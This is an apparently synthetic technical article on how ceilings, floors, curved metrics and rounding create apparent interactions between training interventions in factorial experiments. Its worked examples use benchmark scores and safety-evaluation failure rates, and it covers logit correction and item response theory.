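# Ceiling effects, curved scales and apparent interactions between training interventions

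## What an interaction between two interventions is

Two training interventions interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is in place. An intervention here is any deliberate change to a model's training, such as new data, a different optimiser or an added safety stage.

The question usually comes up when a team has two changes that each help, say a new set of reasoning problems (A) and a different optimiser (B). The team trains one model with neither, one with A, one with B and one with both, and runs all four on the same benchmark. If the joint gain is well below the sum of the separate gains, the team will probably conclude that A and B provide much the same benefit, and drop the more expensive one. If the joint gain exceeds the sum, the team will keep both and perhaps spend a month investigating why they help each other. Both decisions depend on comparing the joint gain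 with the sum of the separate gains, and the result of that comparison can change with the units of the score.

People who build language models often face such decisions, because most published improvements were measured against different baselines. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, put five of them into the same small model. One was a gate on the output of the attention layers, with other layers made narrower to compensate. Adding this change alone to the baseline cut the model's prediction loss by 0.019 nats (the unit of that loss; lower is better), so someone who ran only that test would have kept the gate. Averaged over combinations with the other four changes, its effect was +0.0018 nats, which is within the noise.

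### The 2×2 table

An experiment that tests interventions in combination as well as singly has a factorial design, and each combination is a cell. With two interventions there are four cells. Write y for the score, with the first subscript showing whether A is on and the second whether B is on:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | y₀₀ | y₀₁ |
| A on | y₁₀ | y₁₁ |

The table gives the effect of A twice: y₁₀ − y₀₀ without B, and y₁₁ − y₀₁ with B. The average of the two is the main effect of A. Their difference is the interaction contrast:

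I = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀) = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so A changes the effect of B by the same amount as B changes the effect of A. When I is zero, the interventions are additive on the scale of y. They are usually called superadditive when I is positive and subadditive when it is negative, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses these terms when it applies the formula to the internal outputs of a language model. For some measures, such as a loss or a failure rate, low scores are good. If two interventions each reduce such a score, a negative I means that together they reduce it by more than the sum of their separate reductions.

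The factorial design comes from agricultural research. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the case for it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who argued in 1935 that experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming that one factor acts independently of the rest. Experiments that each vary only one factor can't show whether the factors act independently, because none of them tests A in the presence of B.

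Conventions differ enough between papers to cause mistakes. Frank Yates, who worked out much of the analysis of these designs, divided the contrast by two so that it would have the same precision as the main effects. Sengupta's pairwise contrasts are also halved, so a value of 0.012 nats means that switching one change on alters the benefit of the other by about 0.024 nats. Epidemiologists call the undivided form above the interaction contrast, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. The meaning of "main effect" also varies. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect code written by language models, uses the term for the effect of each factor measured in isolation. Its primary quantity is the actual outcome minus the baseline and the isolated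 effects. With two factors this equals I, but with three it combines the three-way interaction with any pairwise ones.

### From the latent scale to the score

A team cares about a benchmark percentage mainly because it indicates how able the model is or, in a safety evaluation, how strongly it tends to misbehave. The latent scale is the scale on which this unobserved quantity varies. The response curve is the function that turns a position on the latent scale into an expected score.

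Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted curves of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Well above that point the score creeps towards 100%, and well below it towards 0%, so the curve is S-shaped. The authors are frank that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities. They also point out that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, and that random guessing on four-option questions already earns 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds the guessing rate into the curve as a lower limit.

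The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), straightens a plain S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%. It is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding a fixed number of logits multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A score of 50% is 0 logits, 70% is 0.85 and 5% is −2.94. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measures how features of a model's environment affect its rate of unsanctioned actions, prefers this scale to percentage points. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is about ten times as large in logits (1.65 against 0.16). The steps from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% each roughly double the odds, adding about 0.7 logits.

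The logit is one example of a monotone transform, a re-expression of scores that keeps their order but may change their spacing. Logarithms and powers of positive scores are others. Some monotone transforms, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, change only the zero and the size of the unit. If every y becomes ky + m, the four m's cancel (two enter with a plus, two with a minus) and the contrast becomes kI, so an interaction of zero stays zero. A latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues had to fix theirs by picking one benchmark as the reference point. That choice doesn't affect whether there is an interaction, because only a transform that bends the scale can create or remove one.

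### The same two interventions at 70% and at 5%

Suppose interventions A and B each raise a model by 1.5 logits, whether or not the other is present, so their effects are additive on the latent scale by construction. Suppose we test them on two benchmarks, one where the untreated model scores 70% and a harder one where it scores 5%.

| Cell | Logits, easier test | Score | Logits, harder test | Score |
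|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 | 70.0% | −2.94 | 5.0% |
| A only | 2.35 | 91.3% | −1.44 | 19.1% |
| B only | 2.35 | 91.3% | −1.44 | 19.1% |
| Both | 3.85 | 97.9% | 0.06 | 51.4% |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −14.6 points | 0 | +18.2 points |

(The contrasts come from unrounded scores.)

A multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4.5 on both tests, with or without B, but the number of points it adds varies because the response curve is steep in the middle and flat towards its ends. On the easier test, A adds 21.3 points by itself but only 6.6 on top of B, so most readers would call the interventions redundant. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline predicts a joint score of 112.5%, so some shortfall was certain before anyone trained the model with both interventions. On the harder test, A adds 14.1 points by itself and 32.3 on top of B, which the same readers would call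 synergy. The main effect of A also differs, from 14.0 points on the easier test to 23.2 on the harder one.

Medical statisticians compare rates by their ratios as well as in percentage points and logits, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on each of the three scales. On the harder test, A alone multiplies the score by 3.8, and so does B. If the effects multiplied, the pair would raise the score by a factor of 14.6, but the actual factor is 10.3. The same four scores are therefore superadditive in points, less than multiplicative in ratios and exactly additive in logits. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, raises the same problem for studies of risk factors, where even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale.

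*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other when effects are measured as differences, as ratios, or both. If there is no interaction in points, y₁₁ = y₁₀ + y₀₁ − y₀₀. If there is none in ratios, y₁₁ = y₁₀y₀₁/y₀₀. Both equations can hold only if (y₁₀ − y₀₀)(y₀₁ − y₀₀) = 0, which means that at least one of the interventions has no effect on its own. The claim that two effective interventions interact is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified.

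This also happens in real data. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied height in about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. A genetic score for height had different effects in men and women when height was measured in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but on a logarithmic scale the p-value was 0.09. A genetic variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres to a taller person, and a sample this large makes the difference easy to detect. By contrast, sex differences in the genetics of testosterone largely persisted on every scale they tried.

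### What a real interaction would be

The team wants to know whether one intervention changes what the other does to the model. The new optimiser might let the model learn far more from the reasoning problems than the old one did, or a safety stage might undo part of what the model learned from earlier data. On the latent scale, A might move the model by 1.5 logits without B and by 0.5 with it. Findings like these would justify dropping an intervention or looking for a mechanism.

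The percentage table can't establish this by itself, because the four scores don't show the shape of the response curve. Two explanations fit the scores of 70, 91.3, 91.3 and 97.9% exactly. A and B may be fully independent, with the test leaving little room for gains near 100%, or percentage points may track ability faithfully, with B removing two thirds of A's benefit. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the test behaves or results from a harder test.

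A contrast of zero can also depend on the scale. Suppose scores are 70% with neither intervention, 80% with A or B alone, and 90% with both. The contrast is zero in percentage points, but in logits A adds 0.54 without B and 0.81 with it, about 50% more. If the logit is the right scale, the two interventions do interact.

In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call the word "interaction" unfortunate, because statistical interaction means only that effects fail to add and need not imply biological synergy or antagonism. In one of their examples, a Stockholm study of lung cancer, the risk relative to people with neither exposure was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times for people with both. Additive effects would give 30.9 for the last group, and multiplicative effects 221.3. The observed figure is slightly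 above the additive one, by a margin that chance could explain, and far below the multiplicative one. Biological knowledge rarely favours one scale over the other, and they think the data here allow both readings. But the study was meant to help decide whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to help them stop smoking. The number of extra cancers matters for that decision, so the additive scale was the relevant one. A team choosing what to ship may likewise have good reason to care about percentage points on a particular test, but it can't infer a mechanism from them.

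Rescaling can't explain away an interaction in which an intervention helps on its own but hurts when added to another. Walwyn and colleagues give an example, simplifying a trial of text messages meant to help people stop smoking into a 2×2 table. After a month, 41% of those who got neither of two kinds of message were abstinent, compared with 43% of those who got either kind alone and 31% of those who got both. The contrast is −14 points, almost the same as the −14.6 on the easier benchmark. On the benchmark, however, every added intervention raises the score, and the logit turns the contrast into zero, so the interaction is removable. In the trial, each kind of message raises abstinence when it comes alone and lowers it when added to the other. A monotone transform keeps the order of scores, so it can't turn a fall into a rise, and the interaction is non-removable (the psychologist Geoffrey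 Loftus drew attention to this distinction in 1978). The rates are uncertain, though. With 1,310 people across four groups of roughly equal size, a two-point gain is only about half its standard error. The drop from 43% to 31% is hard to attribute to chance, but the small gains, without which there would be no reversal, could easily be due to chance.

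## How ceilings, floors and curved metrics create apparent interactions

On the two benchmarks above, the same independent interventions gave contrasts of −14.6 and +18.2 points only because the response curve bends. The size of this artefact depends on how sharply the curve bends and how far each intervention moves the model.

### The curvature rule

Let f be the response curve and x the untreated model's position on the latent scale. Interventions A and B move the model by a and b, and these distances add, so the model with both sits at x + a + b. If a is small, A alone raises the score by about a times the slope of the curve, f′(x). With B in place, the model starts from x + b, where the slope is roughly f′(x) + b·f″(x). A therefore adds about a·b·f″(x) more than it did without B, and this difference is the interaction contrast:

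I ≈ a · b · f″(x)

The second derivative f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. It is negative where the curve flattens and positive where it steepens. Both f″ and the contrast are zero on a straight line.

For the logistic curve, with positions in logits and the score written as a proportion p, the slope is p(1−p) and the rule becomes

I ≈ a · b · p(1−p)(1−2p)

The apparent interaction is zero at a score of 50%, negative above it and positive below it. In percentage points, it is largest at scores of about 21% and 79%, and it shrinks towards 0 and 100% because neither intervention moves the score much there. But as a share of the interventions' effects, it keeps growing towards both extremes. Dividing the contrast by A's own gain gives b(1−2p), the proportion by which B seems to change A's effect. If B adds 0.2 logits, it seems to reduce A's effect by 12% at a score of 80% and by nearly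 20% close to 100%.

For two interventions worth 0.2 logits each, starting from 80%, the rule gives a contrast of −0.38 points, and the exact figure is −0.37. The rule is much less accurate for the 1.5-logit interventions in the earlier example, because the curvature changes along the way. It gives −18.9 and +9.6 points there. Evaluating it at the midpoint, in logits, between the untreated model and the model with both interventions gives closer estimates of −14.8 and +21.5. If the scores of those two models are equally far on either side of 50%, such as 30% and 70%, the contrast is exactly zero for effects of any size that add in logits.

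Nobody observes a and b directly, but for small effects a team can replace them with the gains in score, G_A and G_B:

I ≈ G_A · G_B · (1−2p) / (p(1−p))

The steepness of the curve cancels out of this version, so the team doesn't need to know it. At 80%, two gains of one point each should produce a contrast of about −0.04 points. If the team measures −3 points instead, the bend of a logistic curve doesn't explain it, and the team should look at noise, a real interaction or some other feature of the scoring.

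### Seven ways of scoring the same two interventions

Score curves on real tests have bends that the plain logistic curve lacks. In the table below, A and B each double the odds of success on a single question, step or attempt (adding 0.69 logits), whether or not the other is present.

| What the score counts | Neither | A or B alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 10% of answer keys wrong | 81.0% | 85.3% | 87.6% | −2.0 points |
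| Correct answers, four options, with guessing | 30.0% | 34.4% | 41.7% | +2.9 points |
| Correct answers, half the questions very hard | 25.5% | 34.3% | 41.9% | −1.2 points |
| Correct steps in ten-step answers | 80.0% | 88.9% | 94.1% | −3.7 points |
| Ten-step answers with every step correct | 10.7% | 30.8% | 54.5% | +3.7 points |
| Successes in a single try | 5.0% | 9.5% | 17.4% | +3.3 points |
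| Any success in 20 tries | 64.2% | 86.5% | 97.8% | −11.0 points |

(The contrasts come from unrounded scores.)

If 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 81% may then be getting 90% of the correctly keyed questions right, which puts it much closer to the ceiling than it looks. An ordinary logit doesn't fix this, because it treats 100% as the ceiling. With the scores in the table, it makes A appear to add 0.31 logits alone and 0.20 with B. Tests of code can have the same fault. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. According to the report, many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

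The usual formula for scores that include guessing is γ + (1−γ)P, where γ is the chance of guessing correctly and P is the success rate without guessing. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) also uses it. With four options γ is 25%, so a model scoring 30% has a P of 6.7%. With this floor, the contrast changes sign at 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. The plain logistic rule puts the change at 50%, so it gets the sign wrong between 50% and 62.5%. An ordinary logit of the scores in the table makes A look stronger with B (0.31) than without it (0.20). Correcting for guessing and a low ceiling is simple if the team knows the guessing rate and the ceiling.

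**Questions of unequal difficulty.** Suppose the untreated model answers half the questions correctly 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average is 25.5%, where the plain logistic rule predicts a positive contrast. The actual contrast is negative because almost all the improvement comes from the easier half, where success rises from 50% to 67% with one intervention and 80% with both. As the model masters the easier questions, its average score levels off near 50% and climbs again only when it starts to solve the hard ones. Although the effects of A and B add in logits on each question, they don't add in the logit of the average, which rises by 0.42 when A is applied alone and by 0.32 when A is added to B. A set of questions with evenly spread difficulties causes less of a problem, since its average still follows a smooth but shallower S-curve.

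**All-or-nothing scoring.** If an answer has k steps and the model gets each step right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability qᵏ. The two ten-step rows show the same answers from the same models, scored in two ways. Counting correct steps gives a contrast of −3.7 points, which makes the interventions look redundant. Accepting only perfect answers gives +3.7, which makes them look synergistic.

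A similar argument was central to a 2023 dispute over "emergent abilities", skills that language models seemed to acquire suddenly once they passed a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from metrics such as exact match, which make steady improvement on each word or symbol look like a leap. This probably explains some cases but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported tasks on which models performed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, and the pattern persisted under continuous metrics.

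Some coding benchmarks give credit if any of several attempts works, and some safety tests count a model as broken if any of several attacks succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the score after k tries is 1−(1−p)ᵏ. At 5% per try, a single attempt is on the steepening part of the curve and the contrast is positive. With 20 tries, the same model scores 64% and the contrast is −11.0 points. Tries at the same question are rarely independent, since some questions are much harder than others, so the real curve doesn't follow this formula exactly.

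### An instruction given twice

A factorial experiment on prompts, where the arithmetic is the same as for training, shows how much a ceiling can affect the results when one cell is missing. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested seven language models on 300 medical multiple-choice questions. The experiment varied the placement of an instruction to reason under eight headings, such as facts, best alternative and final answer. The instruction was present or absent in each of three places, which were the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), before the question and after it. This gave eight cells and 16,800 scheduled answers.

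Measures of how well the models followed the procedure were strongly sub-additive (p < 0.001), but accuracy showed no departure from additivity (p between 0.30 and 0.77). Lavrenko attributes the difference to saturation, with the first copy of the instruction producing most of the available gain.

The main procedural measure is the share of answers that pass all eight automatic checks. It was 88.8% with the instruction in the system message only, 92.6% with it before the question only, and 91.5% with both. A model that never received the instruction has no procedure to follow, so Lavrenko coded the no-instruction condition as 0 for the additivity test. The additive prediction for two copies is therefore 88.8% + 92.6% = 181.4%, and the contrast is −89.9 points. Lavrenko presents the test only as a check for super-additivity, but no result on this measure could have been super-additive, because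 even a perfect score with two copies would have given a contrast of −81 points.

Accuracy is also a bounded measure. Lavrenko measured it at 60.9% without the instruction, and every other cell was within 1.3 points of that. For effects this small, the curvature rule gives an artefact of less than a hundredth of a point. Accuracy looked additive because the instruction hardly affected it, so we can learn little from the comparison about bounded measures in general.

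The four cells that include the system message were all measured and make a fairer 2×2 table. The share of answers passing every check is 88.8% with no further copy, 91.5% with a second copy before the question, 94.5% with one after it, and 93.2% with both. The contrast is −4.0 points, roughly three times its standard error if the cells are treated as independent. In logits it is −0.53, so the ordinary S-curve doesn't account for it either. Extra copies of an instruction are probably redundant to some degree, but the evidence for this is the −4.0 contrast rather than the −89.9.

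These data also include a real case of all-or-nothing scoring. Going from one copy to two raised the average number of checks passed from 7.818 to 7.845 out of eight, a gain of 0.3 percentage points, while the share of answers that passed all eight rose by almost 3 points. If the checks failed independently, 83% of the one-copy answers would have passed all eight, but 90.2% did. Failures cluster in the same answers, so the formula qᵏ exaggerates the bend here.

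### Answers rounded to a few grades

Human raters and model judges often give whole-number grades, which turn a smooth response curve into steps. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the hidden score is 2.2, the boundary between grades 2 and 3 is 2.5, and two factors add 0.2 each. Either factor alone raises the score to 2.4, which still earns a 2. Together they raise it to 2.6, which earns a 3, so the contrast is one full grade. If the hidden score had started at 2.4, either factor alone would have earned a 3, as would both together, so the contrast would have been minus one grade. Averaging over many varied answers smooths the steps but doesn't quite remove them.

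Rahul and colleagues studied bias audits in which a language model reads a description of an invented person and predicts how that person would answer a questionnaire. The auditor tests whether two identity attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, interact in their effect on the predictions. The models' real answers can't show whether a method gives false positives, because nobody knows which interactions in them are real. The team therefore built 150 datasets, 50 from the real answers of each of three models. They added the separate effects of the attributes to noise taken from the real data, with no interaction on this hidden continuous scale. Then they rounded each sum to a questionnaire category, using cut points fixed for each dataset.

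They used several tests on these data, each to check 738 pairs of attribute values for interactions. The table shows how often each test gave at least one false alarm, both on these data and on similar datasets without rounding.

| Method | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Their own test, which compares whole sets of answers | 4.7% | 20.0% |
| Regression on each question, with robust standard errors | 3.3% | 99.3% |
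| Regression on each question, with classical standard errors | 100% | 100% |
| MAIHDA, a multilevel model from social epidemiology | not run | 96.7% |
| PERMANOVA, a permutation test for multivariate data | not run | 73.3% |

Robust regression gives the clearest evidence that rounding does harm, because it works well on continuous answers but fails almost every time on rounded ones (though the two sets of data also differ in how the noise was added). Classical regression fails on both, so its 100% failure rate can't be attributed to rounding. MAIHDA and PERMANOVA were run on only 30 of the datasets and have no continuous result for comparison. The paper's own test probably does better in part because it pools all the questions, which dilutes a departure in any single one. It also misses more genuine interactions that occur in only one question.

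The 20.0% figure excludes alarms for pairs in which rounding alone creates an interaction large enough for the test to detect, about three pairs per dataset on average. Counting those alarms raises the figure to 40.0%, which is also the figure their pre-registration requires if read literally. The 40.0% figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to know whether two factors interact on the latent scale.

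A control experiment by Rahul and colleagues identified the cause of the extra alarms. It kept the coarse noise of rounded data but replaced the expected answers with exactly additive ones. The test then raised an alarm in 4.7% of 2,600 datasets, close to the 5% it was designed for. The extra alarms therefore reflect real interactions in the grades that don't exist in the hidden scores. A bigger sample would produce more of these alarms, because between 660 and 724 of the 738 pairs showed some departure from additivity after rounding, and most of these departures were too small to detect.

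### When the information is gone

As long as the response curve keeps rising, each expected score corresponds to one position on the latent scale, so a monotone transform can in principle remove the curvature. Where the curve is flat, many positions share the same expected score, and no transform can separate them. The transform becomes less useful gradually as the curve flattens, because stretching the scale also amplifies the noise in the scores. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of the logit is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.45 at 99%, and at 100% the logit is infinite.

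Choi tested whether a better scale can distinguish examinees near the ceiling. He simulated examinees whose answers followed logistic curves, keeping the questions fixed while steadily raising the population's ability. He then estimated each person's ability on the usual unbounded scale and on a scale from 0 (no mastery) to 1 (full mastery). When only 0.2% of examinees had perfect scores, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability within the top fifth was 0.545 on the unbounded scale and 0.537 on the bounded one. When 24.7% had perfect scores, the correlations were 0.276 and 0.281. The number of distinct estimates in the top fifth fell from almost 370 to about 43 on both scales.

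The bounded model is not an exact rescaling of the usual one, so it might have ranked people differently, whereas a monotone rescaling leaves every rank correlation unchanged. People who answer every question correctly have identical data, and Choi concludes that the ceiling is a loss of information, not a defect of the scale.

A statistical model can still produce an estimate for a perfect score, but the estimate depends on the method. In Choi's reanalysis of five questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, the estimated mastery of examinees with perfect scores was 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimator. If a team's last three cells all score 100%, an interaction contrast computed from such estimates would reflect the team's choice of estimator rather than an interaction between the interventions.

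How common are such ceilings among the benchmarks in use? Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of that level, they speak of stagnation. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

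where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that noise could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more.

The ranking of benchmarks by this index is fairly stable, but the counts depend on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the usual full number, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 1,000-question benchmark with top scores of 95% and 92%, their formula gives an index of 0.79, while using the full number gives 0.0006. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks in their sample stay in the same one of five bands when the full number is used.

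The index also doesn't measure the flattening that distorts an interaction contrast. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all score 50% would look saturated, although the logistic curve has no bend at that point. A benchmark whose top models are clearly separated, at 90% to 97%, could still produce large negative contrasts. Leaderboards also cover the strongest models, whereas a small research model may score 30% on a benchmark that frontier models have exhausted. At that level, the artefact is usually apparent synergy instead.

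## Choosing a scale before looking at the results

Whether a metric's curvature matters depends on the claim. A forecast of how many users will encounter a failure is about percentages, so it holds whatever the shape of the response curve. Curvature does matter when a team claims that one safety stage weakens another, because that is a claim about the model, and the apparent weakening can come from the curve alone. The team should therefore decide what the comparison is for before it sees the four scores, because afterwards it can often find a scale that gives the answer it prefers.

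Percentage points suit a count of expected failures, since each point is one more failure per hundred attempts. Logarithms suit proportional reductions, such as the claim that a filter removes half of the failures that reach it. A latent scale suits claims about how interventions work, but the team must then defend an assumption about the response curve.

Berrington de González and Cox explain why more than one scale can be legitimate for the same data. A transform that removes an interaction simplifies the conclusions, because one figure then describes the effect of A with or without B, and the result is easier to generalise. But they put interpretability first. Taking the cube root of a measurement might make two effects additive, but unless the measurement is a volume, few readers could say what an effect on its cube root means. For yes-or-no outcomes they accept the logit and some similar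 curves, but say that public health may call for plain probabilities, because differences between probabilities translate into numbers of people.

Choosing the scale doesn't settle the answer. In the asbestos study, the additive scale led to the conclusion that asbestos workers don't need the special programme, because smoking adds about the same absolute risk for exposed and unexposed people. The estimated increase is 20.7 times the baseline risk for unexposed people and 32.9 times for exposed people. The confidence interval for people with both exposures runs from 20.1 to 88.6, so the data are compatible with equal increases but too sparse to establish them.

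They also discuss a study of oral cancer in Indian men that shows the risk of choosing a scale because it removes the interaction from one result. Men who chewed tobacco and drank alcohol had 24.3 times the odds of cancer of unexposed men, close to the 23.7 predicted by multiplying the separate effects. For men who smoked and chewed tobacco, multiplying predicts 22.7, but the observed figure was 8.5. A researcher who chose the multiplicative scale because it fitted chewing and drinking would still find a large interaction between smoking and chewing.

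### One table on three scales

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of test conversations with neither of two safety interventions, in 10% with either one alone, and in 2.5% with both.

| | Rate | Logarithm | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| A only | 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| B only | 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Both | 2.5% | −3.69 | −3.66 |
| Effect of A without B | −30 points | −1.39 | −1.79 |
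| Effect of A with B | −7.5 points | −1.39 | −1.47 |
| Interaction contrast | +22.5 points | 0 | +0.33 |

The contrasts come from unrounded values. Lower rates are better here, so a positive contrast means that the two interventions together reduce the rate by less than the sum of their separate reductions.

**Percentage points** measure how many failures an intervention prevents. In 1,000 conversations like those in the test, A prevents 300 failures if the model doesn't have B and 75 if it does. If A costs the same in both cases, each prevented failure costs four times as much once B is in place. The interaction of +22.5 points can help decide whether A is worth that price, but it doesn't show that A and B do the same job. Their separate reductions add up to 60 points, and the combined reduction couldn't exceed 40 because the untreated model failed only 40% of the time.

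On a logarithmic scale, the contrast in failure rates is zero because A cuts the failure rate to a quarter with or without B. This supports the claim that neither intervention changes the other's proportional effect on failures. Two independent filters that each catch three quarters of what reaches them would produce the same numbers, although we can't infer from the numbers alone that A and B are filters. The claim must specify failures because the result is different for successes. The share of acceptable conversations is 60% with neither intervention, 90% with either one alone and 97.5% with both. A raises that share by half without B but by only 8% with B, which gives a contrast of −0.33 in natural logarithms. In percentage points and logits, counting successes instead of failures changes only the sign of the contrast.

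**Logits.** A divides the odds of misbehaviour by 6 without B and by 4.3 with it. If the logistic curve describes how the tendency to misbehave turns into a failure rate, B weakens A's effect on that tendency by about 18%. The contrast of +0.33 supports only this claim, which depends heavily on the assumption about the curve. The logit and logarithmic results also differ less at low rates, where, as Berrington de González and Cox note, effects that add in logits nearly multiply as rates. If all four rates were a tenth as high, the contrast would still be zero in logarithms and only 0.02 in logits.

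A team that needs more than one of these figures can write down in advance which decision each one will inform and how large a contrast would change that decision.

### Correcting for guessing and faulty answer keys

The plain logit assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. If guessing holds scores above a floor c, or faulty answer keys hold them below a ceiling d, the corrected version is

logit((p − c)/(d − c)) = ln((p − c)/(d − p))

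On the four-option test in the previous section, two interventions that each doubled the odds produced scores of 30.0% with neither, 34.4% with either alone and 41.7% with both. With c = 25% and d = 100%, the ratios inside the logarithm for these scores are 0.071, 0.143 and 0.286. The ratio doubles at each step, so the contrast is zero.

When scores lie close to a limit, the correction depends heavily on where that limit is set. Moving the floor from 22% to 28% changes the contrast from +0.08 to −0.34 logits for the same scores. Both limits should therefore come from evidence outside the four cells, such as the number of answer options or an audit of the answer key. Researchers who predict benchmark scores from a model's training loss often estimate the floor and ceiling along with the rest of the curve. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that this fit is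 sensitive to its starting values and settings.

Even a floor based on the number of answer options can mislead. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In one yes-or-no task, a model called BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. We would expect these results from models that always give the same answer. Their scores are 48.8% and 51.2%, so with a floor of 50% the corrected logit is undefined for BgGPT and −3.7 for Hebrew-Gemma. If an intervention switched a model from one habit to the other, the correction would make this meaningless change look like an enormous effect.

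### Working question by question

Using the correct floor and ceiling doesn't remove the distortion caused by questions of unequal difficulty. In the earlier example, this distortion made A look weaker with B, but it can also make A look stronger with B. A test might have one easy and one hard question (called items), and two interventions might each multiply the odds of success on both items by four, whether or not the other is present.

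| Cell | Easy item | Hard item | Average | Logit of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| A or B alone | 94.1% | 50.0% | 72.1% | 0.95 |
| Both | 98.5% | 80.0% | 89.2% | 2.11 |

A adds 1.39 logits on each item, with or without B. If we average the two items' scores and then take the logit, A adds 0.95 without B and 1.17 with B, a contrast of +0.22. This happens because the average of two logistic curves centred at different points is not a logistic curve. The sign of the error depends on the untreated model's average score. On the same two items, the contrast is −0.22 if that average is 11% and zero if it is 28%.

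Reversing the order of the calculation solves the problem. If we take the logit on each item first and then average, the cells come to 0, 1.39 and 2.77, and the contrast vanishes. Luo and colleagues draw the same distinction between the mean fitted logit and the mean predicted accuracy. The team can't take logits of single answers, though, because each answer is simply right or wrong and its logit is infinite. It has to fit a model to all the answers together:

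logit(Pⱼ) = θ − δⱼ + αA + βB + γAB

Pⱼ is the probability of a correct answer to item j, θ is the ability of the untreated model, and δⱼ is the item's difficulty. A and B each equal 1 when that intervention is on and 0 when it is off. α and β are the effects of A and B alone, and γ is the interaction contrast on the latent scale. For an item with floor cⱼ and ceiling dⱼ, the probability becomes cⱼ + (dⱼ − cⱼ)Pⱼ.

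The formula assumes that an intervention shifts every item by the same number of logits, which is doubtful for training data on a narrow subject. Suppose a test is half algebra and half geometry, and the untreated model gets 50% of each. A adds 3 logits to the algebra items and does nothing for geometry, and B does the opposite. The model then scores 50% untreated, 72.6% with either intervention alone and 95.3% with both. The contrast is exactly zero in percentage points, but the logit of the average gives +1.05, a false synergy. Percentage points are the right scale here because A and B affect separate questions, so their gains in correct answers add up. The item-level model can also handle this case if it has separate effects for algebra and geometry, but the team must define the groups beforehand. If it forms them after inspecting the answers, it can easily mistake noise for specialisation.

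### Item response theory

Four right-or-wrong answers, one from each cell, are too few to tell us much about an item's difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, can estimate difficulty using other test takers' answers to the same item. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, sets the logit of the probability of a correct answer equal to ability minus difficulty, as the formula above does within each cell. The two-parameter model multiplies that difference by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply success on the item rises with ability. If the effects of A and B add on the ability scale, they also add in logits on each item, because the same discrimination multiplies both.

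Researchers first estimate the items' properties from many test takers, a stage called calibration. They can then hold these properties fixed and place new models on the scale. Truong and colleagues calibrated 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks on 6,612 saved versions of language models. They report that 50 questions per benchmark were then enough to estimate reliably how performance grows with training compute. A team with four models could use such a calibration to estimate each model's ability and compute the contrast from the four estimates. The team would probably need more than 50 questions, because the contrast combines the errors of all four estimates.

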